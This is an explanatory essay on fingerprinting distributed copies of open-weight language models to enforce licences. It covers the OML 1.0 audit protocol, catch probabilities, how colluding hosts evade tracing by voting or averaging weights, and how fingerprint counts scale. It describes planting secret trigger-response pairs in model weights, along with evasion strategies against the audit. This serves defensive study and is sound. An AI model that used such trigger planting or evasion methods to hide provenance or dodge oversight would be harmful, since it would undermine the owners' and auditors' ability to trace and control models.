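# Fingerprint count, coalition size and licence incentives in protecting distributed copies of open-weight AI models

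## How does a platform mark and audit each copy of an open-weight model?

The weights of a language model are the numbers its developer obtains by training it. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell the model's answers. Others publish it for download, which makes the model open-weight. A hospital or bank can then run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and can train it further for its own work. But a developer that publishes a model gives up control of it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, notes that nobody can recall a model after its release.

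A developer may still attach a licence. Meta has released Llama models under a licence that gives no rights to a company with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta expressly grants them. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, point out that Meta can enforce such a term only if it can recognise models derived from Llama, and an outsider sees only the answers a service returns. Model fingerprinting is one way to recognise them. Before release, the owner trains the model to give a particular response to a particular prompt, called the key. The owner keeps this pair, called a fingerprint, secret. Later the owner sends the key to a suspected service, as any customer might, and checks for the secret response.

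### One file for everybody, or one copy per host

If everybody downloads the same file, every copy carries the same fingerprints. A service that gives the right response to a key is good evidence that it runs the model or something derived from it. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) uses a common set of fingerprints for a whole model family to check which later models descend from it. But a common set cannot show whose download is running, or whether the company running it has kept to its licence.

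A dispute in March 2026 shows why identifying a model is not enough to prove a licence breach. Cursor, which makes coding software, launched a model called Composer 2, and reports soon followed that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Kimi's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display attribution prominently, and Cursor's interface did not mention Kimi. Moonshot at first raised a possible breach, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. It then stated, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor did not dispute which model it had used, and one of its employees said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining,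 as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported. No test of the model's answers could have shown whether Cursor had permission. *DistDNA* (2026), which covers recognising models from their answers to ordinary queries, also warns that a claim of licence violation needs evidence beyond similar responses.

A platform can instead give each host its own copy under licence, with its own selection of fingerprints, and record who received which copy. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, call this a semi-open ecosystem. The hosts still hold the weights and can modify them.

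Restricted releases sometimes leak. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unknown model, miqu-1-70b, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a link appeared on the forum 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, which means its weights were rounded so that it would run on smaller machines. He did not explain in that statement what the watermark was, or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. A company that gave the same file to several early-access customers would have had no technical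 way to tell which of them had leaked it.

### Planting a key and its response

In this field, a "watermark" usually traces a piece of text to the model that wrote it, while a "fingerprint" identifies the model itself. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) draw this distinction in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. A typical text watermark changes the probabilities with which the model picks words, so that a detector can find a statistical pattern in the text without querying the model. A fingerprint doesn't affect ordinary text and appears only when somebody sends the model the key.

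The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classifies planted key-response pairs as "invasive fingerprinting" and notes that much of the literature used to call them model watermarks. Hybrid methods train a watermark into the weights and then look for it across many answers. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) favours these hybrids, arguing that odd key-response pairs can attract notice and that an exact match is fragile once a host changes how it serves the model. The audit scheme below still uses secret pairs because it needs many separate tests to assign to individual copies.

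The planting itself is ordinary fine-tuning, that is, a short spell of extra training on chosen examples. For each key x and response y, the platform adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

−log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the response after reading the key. The loss falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. Cheng and colleagues made their keys by asking another language model for a paragraph that began with a random word and keeping its first 16 tokens (words or pieces of words); another random word served as the response. Planting 1,024 such pairs in a model of seven billion parameters took them about an hour on four modest graphics processors. To protect the model's other abilities, they kept averaging the new weights with the old ones during training.

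Nasery and colleagues choose responses that are unusual but still make sense. In their example, the response to the key "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role" is "as enzymes in the body". Such a response disturbs the model less than an unrelated one would, but another model is more likely to give it by accident.

Hosts also tend to wrap each user's question in their own instructions, such as an order to answer cheerfully, and this can stop a fingerprint from working. Cheng and colleagues tested an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B with 1,024 fingerprints and found that only 47.1% of the fingerprint responses still appeared under ten test wrappers. When they trained with a different set of wrappers, 98.1% appeared, with no loss on their benchmark.

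### The OML 1.0 protocol

OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Cheng and colleagues, who work at three American universities and the Sentient Foundation, first posted the design in the autumn of 2024. They also consider stricter methods that would prevent unauthorised use. One is to run the model on encrypted data, but they estimate that this often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as normal. OML 1.0 is instead designed to catch hosts after they cheat, an approach they call "next-day security".

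1. A host signs a licence with the platform, the body that acts for the model's owner, and lodges a deposit. The licence covers a fixed number of queries or a fixed period.
2. The platform plants a set of fingerprints in a copy of the model and sends the host that copy. It keeps the keys and responses to itself.
3. Whenever a user sends a query, the host forwards it to the platform. The platform records it and returns a signed permission, a string of characters that only the platform can produce. The host then runs the model and answers the user. The owner charges according to the record.
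4. An auditor (the paper's word is "prover") poses as a user and sends the service one of the hidden keys.
5. The auditor passes the key and the service's answer to the platform, which looks first for a permission. If it finds one, the matter ends there, since the host has reported the query like any other.
6. If there is no permission, the platform compares the answer with the response it planted in that host's copy. A match means that the host ran the model without reporting it, and the host loses its deposit. Without a match the platform takes no action.

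The order of the checks matters because an honest host's copy also gives the planted response. A match is a violation only if the host lacks permission. Evidence of whether the host had permission was missing in the Cursor affair, where Moonshot had to consult its contracts.

Keeping this record reduces users' privacy. In the version of the protocol that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail, the platform sees every user's query, and they concede that fingerprinting loses its privacy advantage once the owner wants payment per use. Privacy is a good part of what draws a hospital to open weights. The audit also covers only services that an auditor can query, so a company that runs its copy only for its own staff could skip permissions for years.

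The basic protocol also depends on the auditor being honest. A dishonest auditor could leak the keys to the host, or frame the host by inventing a response. Cheng and colleagues therefore extend the design to many auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Each holds a separate batch of keys, so a leak compromises only that batch, and none knows the responses, so an invented one will almost certainly be wrong. This last protection depends on responses that are hard to guess. In their main experiments, Nasery and colleagues draw each response from just three candidate tokens, so an auditor who knew the method and could run the original model would guess right about one time in three.

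The platform could also falsely claim, after seeing a model's answer, that the answer was a fingerprint. Russinovich and colleagues guard against this with a hash function, a standard cryptographic routine that turns any input into a number nobody can predict or steer. They hash each question together with the full list of questions, and the result picks the response from a fixed list of 256. To pass off ten answers it had already seen as planted responses, the platform would need the hash to pick the matching response for all ten questions, with a 1 in 256 chance for each.

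### The chance of catching a host that under-reports

Suppose a host gets permission for a fraction a of its queries and skips the rest to save fees. It cannot tell keys from ordinary questions, so each key has probability a of falling among the queries it reported. The host escapes only if every key does. With n keys tested, that happens with probability

aⁿ,

and the platform catches the host with probability 1 − aⁿ. (The appendix of *OML* labels 1 − aⁿ as the probability of evasion, which is a slip. The main text has it right, with the symbol standing for the unreported share instead.)

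With n = 1,024, a host that licenses less than 98.6% of its queries gets caught with probability above 1 − 10⁻⁶. With n = 8,192 the threshold rises to 99.8%. Turned round, the same formula gives the number of keys the platform must test to push the chance of escape below one in a million:

| Share of queries the host reports | Keys needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 132 |
| 95% | 270 |
| 99% | 1,375 |
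| 99.9% | 13,809 |

Large-scale cheating is easy to catch because the number of keys needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share the host hides. Nearly all the effort therefore goes into detecting the last percent or two, where the owner has least to lose. A platform with about a thousand keys per copy can limit undetected losses from a lone host to around 1.4% of its fees. If the deposit is large, the chance of escaping detection probably doesn't have to be as low as one in a million to deter cheating.

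These figures hold only if all n keys work, and a host is free to fine-tune its copy. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1,024 fingerprints on a standard set of instructions, 712 survived. The exponent is then 712, and the threshold slips from 98.6% to about 98.1%, which is tolerable. (Each key also works only once, because testing it reveals it to the host.)

The assumption that the host skips permissions blindly is a more serious worry. Cheng and colleagues assume the host knows how the platform makes fingerprints, but not the particular pairs. Such a host would know that keys are the first 16 tokens of paragraphs, and few people send a chat service half a sentence. It could report every query that looks like a paragraph opening and skip the others, and aⁿ would no longer describe its risk. Keys therefore need to resemble the queries the tested service normally receives,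 in form as well as wording.

The formula also treats a single unreported match as proof, which is unfair to companies that run some other model and so have no permissions to show. Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave a planted response less than once in a thousand tries. They ask ten questions and require two matches, which puts the chance of a false alarm at about 4.5 in 100,000. Over 1,024 keys, however, a rate of one in a thousand would produce at least one accidental match 64% of the time. It seems better for the platform to require ten unreported matches. The chance of a false alarm would then drop below one in a million, and the platform would still catch, with probability above 1 − 10⁻⁶, any host that reported less than 96.8% of its queries. It would have to require considerably more matches if it used the sensible-sounding responses of Nasery and colleagues,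 because most of the unmarked models they tried gave those responses a probability of up to about 0.1 on most keys.

### Copies, coalitions and fingerprints

The audit checks whether a known host paid. After a leak like Mistral's, the owner instead wants to know which copy a service's model came from. For that, the platform needs a table of which fingerprints went into which copies. Three numbers describe the table's size: N, the number of copies the platform distributes; M, the total number of different fingerprints across all copies; and the load per copy, the number of those M fingerprints that a single copy carries.

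Copies can share fingerprints as long as their selections differ. Without sharing, M would be N times the load, so 2,048 copies with 1,024 fingerprints each would need more than two million. In one experiment, Nasery and colleagues simulated N = 2,048 copies and put each fingerprint into each copy at random with probability 0.243. With M = 2,048, the average load is about 498. A service that runs one of these copies unaltered gives the planted response to about 498 of the 2,048 keys. Any other copy carries only about 121 of those 498, so the right copy is easy to identify.

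The remaining number, K, is the size of the largest coalition the scheme must withstand. A coalition is a group of copies whose holders run them together to avoid being identified. If a host cheats alone, K is 1.

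## Why do unique fingerprints fail when hosts pool their copies?

Suppose hosts A and B each receive a copy with 1,024 fingerprints, none of which appears in the other copy, and run the two copies side by side behind one service. When an auditor sends a key from A's copy, that copy gives the planted response, while B's copy, which never learned it, gives an ordinary answer; the reverse happens with B's keys. On ordinary questions the two copies mostly agree, at least on the first word or so, because they are the same model apart from brief fine-tuning. A disagreement is therefore a good sign that somebody is testing the service, so the hosts can spot keys they have never seen.

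Planting more unique fingerprints doesn't help, because each one produces the same disagreement between the copies. A company could also pool copies on its own if it obtained two through subsidiaries.

### What a coalition does when its copies disagree

A coalition that refuses to answer whenever its copies disagree never reveals a unique fingerprint, but it also refuses to answer some honest users, because separately fine-tuned copies won't agree on everything. Cheng and colleagues also consider a coalition that returns the most common answer, a strategy that needs at least three copies to work well. With two copies, every key produces a tie, and a coalition that breaks ties at random still returns about half the planted responses, which is enough to convict both hosts.

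Nasery and colleagues add minority voting, in which the coalition gives the answer that the fewest copies produce. With three or more copies and unique fingerprints, this would expose the coalition, because the rarest answer to a key is the planted one. Minority voting can help the coalition only if the platform has put the same fingerprint in several copies, because the planted response may then be the common answer.

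In the worst case, the coalition chooses freely whenever its copies disagree. If it always used A's answer, its service would behave exactly like A's copy running alone, and no set of keys could reveal that B took part. Cheng and colleagues cite a result from combinatorics which implies that no procedure can guarantee identifying the whole coalition, even if every possible group of copies has its own fingerprint. Auditors can realistically aim to identify at least one member with high probability.

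### Shared fingerprints and the unanimity condition

The remedy is to put each fingerprint in many copies, so that the copies held by any small coalition have some fingerprints in common. If A's and B's copies share a fingerprint, both give the planted response to its key. The hosts see the two copies agree, as they do on most queries, and have no reason to suspect a test.

In the earlier simulation by Nasery and colleagues, each copy carried each of 2,048 fingerprints with probability 0.243, so three copies share about 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29 fingerprints. A copy outside the coalition carries only about seven of those 29, so the responses are still evidence against the members. With more than about 2,048 fingerprints, the simulated platform identified a member of a three-copy coalition almost every time, whether the coalition refused, followed the majority, followed the minority or used the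 best evasion strategy the researchers could construct.

These results depend on the unanimity condition, which the older literature on tracing leaked digital media calls the marking assumption. A coalition must give any fingerprint response that all its copies give, and it cannot give one that none of them holds. Without the first requirement, a coalition could suppress the 29 shared responses along with all the others, and the auditor would learn nothing. Without the second, it could frame an innocent host by giving responses that belong to that host's copy. Every guarantee about coalitions needs some protection against both suppression and framing.

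The condition is fairly reasonable for a coalition that compares answers. The coalition could suppress shared responses only by tampering with answers on which all its copies agree, and those are most of the answers its customers pay for. It could frame an outsider only by guessing both that a prompt is a key, with no sign of this from its own copies, and what the response should be. The condition fails if hosts can recognise keys by their form, because they can then refuse to answer those prompts regardless of what their copies say. Making keys look like ordinary queries therefore matters even more against a coalition than against a lone host.

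Another weakness is that the condition applies to what the copies answer when the coalition runs them, which may differ from what the platform planted. When Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1,024 fingerprints on a standard instruction set, 77% survived. If each member of a three-copy coalition fine-tunes its copy first, a shared fingerprint that disappears from just one copy becomes a disagreement that the coalition can suppress. If the three copies lose fingerprints independently, only 0.77³, or 46%, of the shared ones survive in all three, which leaves about 13 of the 29. If all three tend to lose the same ones, about 22 remain. The platform would need to plant more fingerprints to compensate. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work.

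### Averaging the weights

A coalition that compares answers has to run several copies for every query. Hosts can instead average each weight across their copies once and serve the resulting model, which takes no more compute to run than one copy.

A coalition that merges its copies by averaging their weights never sees them disagree, so it never has to choose how to handle a disagreement. Whether the merged model still gives a response that the copies shared depends on the network. Averaging the weights of two networks is not the same as averaging their answers, so only an experiment can show whether the response survives.

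Nasery and colleagues averaged a marked Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's unmarked Instruct version of the same model, and Cheng and colleagues averaged four marked language models. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) averaged two marked image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. The fingerprints in a classifier are "trigger" pictures, each with a label the owner has chosen.

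| Experiment | Models averaged with equal weights | Fingerprints | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasery and colleagues | One marked and one unmarked language model | 1,024 in the marked model | 61.1% survived |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four marked language models | 256 in each, none shared | 100% survived with natural-language keys, 72% with keys made of random tokens |
| Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues | Two marked image classifiers | A different set in each | Most of the marks' accuracy disappeared, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high |

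Going by the result with four language models, a coalition's merged file would carry all 1,024 fingerprints and incriminate all four hosts. Cheng and colleagues ran this test for another purpose, to see whether several parties could each plant a share of the fingerprints, but they also conclude that merging is a much weaker attack than comparing answers.

A marked model with half the weight lost 39% of its fingerprints, even though models with a quarter of the weight lost none. One likely reason is that it carried more fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues found that planting more fingerprints lowered the average probability of each planted response, which leaves more of them close to being forgotten. The other model in the merge also affects survival, which was 74.1% in an equal merge with the unmarked base model, compared with 61% here. Survival also depends heavily on the weighting. In merges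 with the Instruct model, 95.1% of fingerprints survived when the marked model had nine-tenths of the weight, but only 10.6% when it had a fifth. At a fifth, though, the host is mostly serving the other model and has probably lost much of what made the licensed copy worth having.

The classifiers were trained differently from licensed language models. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues study federated learning, in which several data owners train a model together without sharing their data. Their networks started from random weights, and the copies could drift apart as the owners trained them and a central server marked them in each round. Licensed copies of a language model share a long pretraining and differ only by the fine-tuning that added their fingerprints, so the average of their weights is probably close to each copy. The classifier result is therefore a warning about merging in general,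 but a poor guide to how many fingerprints a language model would lose.

The experiments also measure different things. When a marked model loses fingerprints in a merge with an unmarked one, nothing has broken the unanimity condition, because one of the two models never held them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues measure violations directly. In their main scheme every copy learns the same trigger pictures, but each copy has its own labels for them. Suppose A's copy learns to label a picture "ship" and B's learns to label it "frog". The merged model may answer either without breaking the condition, but if it answers "dog", it has broken it. Over T triggers, the violation rate is

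(1/T) Σ [ŷᵢ ∉ Yᵢ],

where ŷᵢ is the merged model's label for trigger i, Yᵢ is the set of labels that the members' copies learned for it, and the bracket counts one when the label is outside that set and zero otherwise. With standard training the rate remained high. The audit could identify a lone thief but failed against coalitions.

An equivalent test for language models would average copies that share fingerprints and count how many of the shared responses disappear. Neither language-model experiment in the table did this. Unshared fingerprints survived at a quarter of the weight, which suggests that shared ones, supported by every copy in the merge, would survive well.

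### Training copies to survive a merge

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues reduce violations by rehearsing the attack during training. The server holds every copy, so while it marks copy j it can pick five others, average each of them with copy j, and test the results. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

Σₘ min( L(Wⱼ, θⱼₘ), L(Wₘ, θⱼₘ) ).

Here θⱼₘ is the average of the weights of copies j and m. L(Wⱼ, θⱼₘ) is the merged model's loss on the triggers when copy j's labels count as correct, and L(Wₘ, θⱼₘ) is its loss when copy m's labels do. Only the smaller loss counts, so the server penalises the merged model when its labels match neither copy's. The server also adjusts the trigger pictures so that even small differences between copies produce different labels.

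By the end of training, the server could identify a member of every two-copy coalition in samples of 100, on both networks in the main comparison. When coalitions pooled five copies, it missed none on the network with 100 categories but 54% on the one with ten. More categories may help because each answer then carries more information, which would favour language models, whose vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens. But the two networks also differ in design, so this is only a guess.

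Coalitions were harder to catch when, besides averaging their copies, they deleted the smallest weights and fine-tuned the merged model on their combined data. Detection then remained likely only up to three copies with ten categories and four copies with 100, well short of a coalition of ten. False accusations were less of a problem. The researchers saw none with the accepted error rate set at one in a million, so they raised it to one in ten to get a measurable number. After a real leak, the server then accused an innocent owner in at most 4.2% of cases. When it tested independently trained models that carried no marks, it wrongly accused somebody in 8.4% of cases, still within the accepted rate.

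The rehearsal could also work for language models, because a platform holds every copy it issues. But it would take a lot of computation with billions of weights, and a platform that issues copies one at a time could not go back and retrain those already in use. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues have tested the method only on classifiers. They suggest that a generative model would need an additional component, such as a private classifier that turns each answer into a label. Fingerprints with one-token responses may make this unnecessary, since the response is already a choice from a fixed list. They also found that triggers made from natural pictures produced more violations than triggers made from random noise, so an auditor of language models, who needs natural-looking keys, may have to accept more violations too.

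*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme of this general kind for language models in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Each licensee's copy carries its own string of symbols. A secret trigger for each position in the string changes the routing, which changes the probabilities of the next token. Liu and colleagues report that the scheme resists weight averaging by coalitions up to a size the owner can set, within limits imposed by the capacity of the code and the number of licensees. This is encouraging, but the scheme does not quite provide the audit described earlier. To identify a copy from outside, the owner needs token probabilities, which a service may not disclose, and a host could filter out the triggers because they are odd strings or invented words. Liu and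 colleagues expect the owner to rely mainly on obtaining the suspect's weights, for example through a court order.

### Making merged copies useless

An owner could also try to stop a merge from producing a working model. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) do this for image generators in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*. Before releasing a copy, the owner scrambles some of its weights in a way that cancels out within that copy.

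Suppose one user's copy multiplies a signal by 2 and then by ½, which leaves it unchanged. Another user's copy multiplies it by −2 and then by −½, with the same result. If the two users average their copies, both multipliers become zero and the signal vanishes. The full method combines sign flips like these with random rescaling and reordering of the network's channels.

Fei and colleagues measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones; lower scores are better. A single copy scored about 24. The average of two unscrambled copies scored 23.6, so merging them did not reduce quality, but the average of two scrambled copies scored 79.5. Coalitions of three to 20 copies also produced unusable pictures, as did three more elaborate ways of combining two copies.

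The scrambling did not protect the fingerprint, which in this method is a 48-bit code hidden in every picture. After a merge of two copies, the code matched each user's own on only about 75% of bits, with or without scrambling. The unanimity condition predicts this result. Two random codes agree on half their bits. If the merged model keeps all of those and matches one user or the other on each remaining bit, the average match is 50% + 25% = 75%. If it had lost many of the agreed bits, the match would have been lower. Larger merges behave much like a majority vote on each bit. A vote among 20 random codes would match each member's code on about 59% of bits, and Fei and colleagues measured 58.9%. Averaging therefore seems to have preserved nearly all the code bits the copies shared, at least in a method where one jointly trained network writes every user's code.

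Scrambling should also work on language models, whose units an owner can likewise reorder and rescale without changing the answers. It may be easier to undo there, because two licensed copies are nearly identical underneath the scrambling. Hosts might be able to line up the units again before averaging, and the merging methods that Cheng and colleagues cite include one built to handle reordered units. Scrambling would also hinder honest hosts, since people commonly merge models to combine their abilities.

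Scrambling the copies would not stop hosts from comparing answers, because each one still works normally by itself. But it could take away the cheap form of collusion, so that a coalition would have to pay to run all its copies side by side.

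## Why does the number of fingerprints grow only with the logarithm of the number of copies?

The platform has to distribute fingerprints among the copies so that it can trace a coalition's answers to one of its members. Issuing more copies makes this harder, but only slowly. Going from a thousand copies to a billion roughly doubles the number of fingerprints needed. The reason is easiest to see with a single dishonest host.

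### Finding one host among N

Suppose a platform has issued 1,000 copies, and an anonymous service is running one of them unaltered. Before release, the platform gave each copy a ten-digit binary number. It put the first fingerprint in every copy whose first digit is 1, the second in every copy whose second digit is 1, and so on. The auditor recovers the copy's number by sending the service all ten keys in order and writing down a 1 for each planted response and a 0 for each ordinary answer.

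Ten binary digits are enough for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies, 20 for about a million and 30 for about a billion. For N copies, the number of fingerprints is log₂ N, rounded up, which is how many times one has to double 1 to reach at least N. No assignment can do better with yes-or-no answers, because M answers have only 2ᴹ possible combinations and each copy needs a different one.

The platform could also toss a coin to decide whether each copy carries each fingerprint. Each answer then rules out about half of the remaining copies, but two copies might carry the same set of fingerprints. *Synchronization-Free Algebraic Fingerprints for Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with identities hidden in the text a model writes, shows that with λ more yes-or-no marks than log₂ N, the probability of failing to single out the right identity is below 2^−λ. Seven extra marks bring it under 1%, so 17 random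 fingerprints are enough for 1,000 copies.

By this count, the 48-bit code that Fei and colleagues hide in pictures could distinguish 281 trillion users if none of them pool their copies. Two hosts who pool theirs can defeat a binary numbering. For example, copies 0101010101 and 1010101010 have no fingerprint in common. If the hosts refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, the auditor reads 0000000000 and blames whoever holds copy zero. The hosts could also frame a company of their choice, because for each digit they have one copy that gives a 1 and one that gives a 0.

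### Clearing innocent copies a group at a time

Cheng and colleagues offer a procedure for coalitions that refuse to answer when their copies disagree. The auditor looks for copies that cannot be in the coalition and clears them in batches. If the coalition has at most K copies, a round goes like this:

1. Split the copies still under suspicion into K + 1 groups of about equal size.
2. For each group, take a fingerprint that is in every copy outside the group and in none inside it.
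3. Send the service all K + 1 keys.
4. If the service gives a planted response, clear the group that lacks that fingerprint.

The auditor then repeats the round with the remaining copies. A refusing coalition gives a planted response only when all its copies hold the fingerprint, so a planted response clears the group that lacks that fingerprint. Every round clears at least one group, because K copies can occupy at most K of the K + 1 groups.

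Take six copies, with K = 2 and a coalition made up of copies 1 and 4.

| Round | Groups | Fingerprint the service reveals | Copies cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | The one missing from {5,6} | 5 and 6 |
| 2 | {1,2}, {3}, {4} | The one missing from {3} | 3 |
| 3 | {1}, {2}, {4} | The one missing from {2} | 2 |

In the first round, copies 1 and 4 both carry the fingerprint missing from {5,6}, so both give the planted response and the service returns it. Copy 1 lacks the fingerprint missing from {1,2}, and copy 4 lacks the one missing from {3,4}, so the service refuses to answer those two keys. The second and third rounds work the same way and leave only copies 1 and 4.

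The refusals in the last round are evidence too. Among the three remaining suspects, only copy 1 lacks the first fingerprint. If copy 1 were innocent, the whole coalition would carry that fingerprint and would have given the response. The refusal therefore convicts copy 1, and the same reasoning convicts copy 4. (This inference is unsafe if a host's fine-tuning may have erased the fingerprint. Clearing is safer, because a lost fingerprint produces no planted response and so clears nobody.)

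Each round takes K + 1 keys and leaves at most K/(K + 1) of the suspects. Getting from N suspects to the coalition takes at most about K log₂ N rounds, so the auditor needs at most about

K(K + 1) log₂ N

queries. For K = 2 this is about 60 queries with a thousand copies and 120 with a million. Each doubling of N adds six.

### Why the groups have to be random

In the example, the platform chose the second set of groups after seeing the result of the first. A real platform can't do that, because it cannot add fingerprints to copies the hosts already have. It could prepare groups for every possible sequence of results, but with K = 2 each round can clear any of three groups, so there are 59,049 possible sequences after ten rounds.

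Cheng and colleagues instead draw many random groupings before release, each dividing all N copies into K + 1 equal groups, and plant the fingerprints for every grouping. The auditor works through them in turn. An answered key still clears every suspect in its group, although a random grouping won't divide the remaining suspects evenly. While many suspects remain, each round has at least a 50% chance of clearing half as many as an even split would. Once only a few remain, the cleared group may contain none of them, and the auditor has to wait for a grouping that separates them from the coalition.

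Allowing for these wasted rounds, the total number of fingerprints is of the order of

(K² log N + K⁴ log K) × log(1/δ),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The second term pays for the last few suspects and doesn't involve N at all.

Cheng and colleagues accept that the procedure gives no guarantee against coalitions that choose freely which answer to give when their copies disagree. In the first round of the example, the two hosts could have used copy 4's answer to the key that copy 1 does not recognise. The auditor would then have cleared {1,2}, including the guilty copy 1.

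The paper states the same bound for coalitions of up to 2K − 1 copies that vote by majority, but its argument for this case seems to have a gap. With K = 2, three guilty copies may fall into three different groups. Each fingerprint is then in two of the three copies, a majority, so the service gives all three responses and the auditor clears guilty copies.

### Random assignment and a running score

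Nasery and colleagues, five of whom also worked on OML, have a simpler rule that works against coalitions of either kind. The platform puts each fingerprint into each copy at random, with the same probability p. The auditor sends the keys, and for each planted response that comes back, the platform adds one point to the score of every copy that carries that fingerprint. It then accuses the copy with the highest score.

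If a service runs one copy unaltered, that copy scores Mp on average and any other copy about Mp². These are the 498 and 121 of the earlier simulation, where p was 0.243. (The paper prints the two averages as Np and Np², with the number of copies where the number of fingerprints belongs.)

Scoring is also less vulnerable to mistakes than clearing. Under the group procedure, one accidental match can clear a guilty copy for good, but under the scoring rule it only adds a point to some copies. Scoring also doesn't require the auditor to know one result before choosing the next key, which helps when some auditors are dishonest. Cheng and colleagues point out that a procedure whose steps depend on earlier results has to be repeated until an honest auditor completes it, but a fixed set of tests can lose some answers and still work if an honest auditor asks enough questions.

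The rule also suits a platform that signs up hosts over several years. To issue a new copy, the platform randomly selects again from the same M fingerprints and doesn't have to change any existing copy.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Consider first a coalition that refuses to answer whenever its copies disagree, and suppose the auditor has collected F planted responses. Every member carries all F of those fingerprints, so every member scores F. An innocent copy carries each one with probability p, independently of the others, and matches the members' score only if it carries them all. The probability of that is

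pᶠ.

With p = 0.243, an innocent copy has a 24% chance of matching one answer, but only about three chances in a million of matching nine. The probability that at least one of N innocent copies matches is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, N × pᶠ. Mathematicians call this the union bound. To keep the sum below δ, the auditor needs

F ≥ ln(N/δ) / ln(1/p),

where ln is the natural logarithm, about 0.69 times log₂.

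The logarithm arises because adding copies multiplies the number of ways to accuse the wrong host, while each additional shared answer multiplies the chance of a wrong accusation by p. If the accepted error rate δ is 1%, increasing the number of copies N from a thousand to a billion raises ln(N/δ) from 11.5 to 25.3, so the auditor needs 18 shared answers instead of nine.

A coalition that can choose its answers may give some planted responses from fingerprints that only one or two members carry. Under the unanimity condition, at least one member must carry each of these fingerprints, so the members' scores add up to at least F. If there are K members, at least one scores F/K or more. An innocent copy still has an expected score of only pF, because the coalition cannot tell which fingerprints outsiders carry and so cannot deliberately raise their scores. The platform therefore sets p below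 1/K. The simulation's value of 0.243 satisfies this for coalitions of three.

An innocent copy is now dangerous only if luck takes it from an average of pF to F/K. The chance of a deviation that large falls exponentially as F grows, as it does when someone hopes for 60% heads in a longer and longer series of coin tosses. It is at most e^(−cF), where c depends on p and K but not on N. Adding up N such chances gives

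N × e^(−cF) ≤ δ, or F ≥ ln(N/δ)/c.

Nasery and colleagues derive a count of 2K ln(2N/δ) planted responses for N copies, a coalition of K members and an error rate of δ. For a coalition of three and an error rate of 1%, that is 74 responses with a thousand copies and 157 with a billion. The constant c shrinks as the coalition grows, so extra members raise the number of responses the platform needs far more than extra copies do.

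This argument depends on keeping the table of assignments secret. A coalition that obtained the table could look up a rival's fingerprints and, whenever its own copies disagreed, give the planted response only if the rival's copy also carried it. The rival's score would then no longer depend on chance, so neither bound would hold.

### From answers to fingerprints

The platform has to plant more than F fingerprints, because a coalition reveals only some of them. Take three copies that refuse to answer when they disagree. A fingerprint separates them from a particular innocent copy only if all three carry it and the innocent copy doesn't, which has probability

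p³(1 − p) = 0.243³ × 0.757 ≈ 1.09%.

The innocent copy remains tied with the members only if all M fingerprints fail to separate it, and the probability of that is about (1 − 0.0109)ᴹ. Multiplying by N and requiring the result to be at most 1% gives the last column of this table:

| Copies, N | ln(N/δ) for δ = 0.01 | Shared answers needed, F | Fingerprints to plant, M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 9 | 1,055 |
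| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 14 | 1,687 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 25.3 | 18 | 2,320 |

Doubling the number of copies doubles the bound on the error, and adding about 63 fingerprints brings it back to its original value. If a platform planned for 1,000 hosts and signed up 2,000, its bound would rise from 1% to 2%, which would probably be acceptable.

The same calculation gives 1,120 fingerprints for the 2,048 copies that Nasery and colleagues simulated. Their simulation needed nearly twice as many, but its coalitions also tried cleverer strategies than refusing, so the two figures are reasonably consistent.

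### Schemes without the logarithm

Russinovich and colleagues handle collusion differently, by giving every pair of copies at least two fingerprints in common, because their ownership test requires two matches. N copies form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so they put the total at N(N − 1) fingerprints or more. For 1,000 copies the minimum is 999,000 fingerprints, with 1,998 in each copy. Ten times as many copies would need about a hundred times as many fingerprints.

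The total is so large because it assumes that each fingerprint is reserved for a single pair of copies. In the simulation by Nasery and colleagues, any two copies share about 121 fingerprints, yet the whole scheme uses only 2,048. A design that reserved two fingerprints for each pair would need almost 4.2 million for the same number of copies. It would also fail against three hosts who refuse to answer when their copies disagree, since no fingerprint would be in all three copies. Each new copy would need fingerprints in common with every copy already issued, so the platform would have to plant spare ones in advance.

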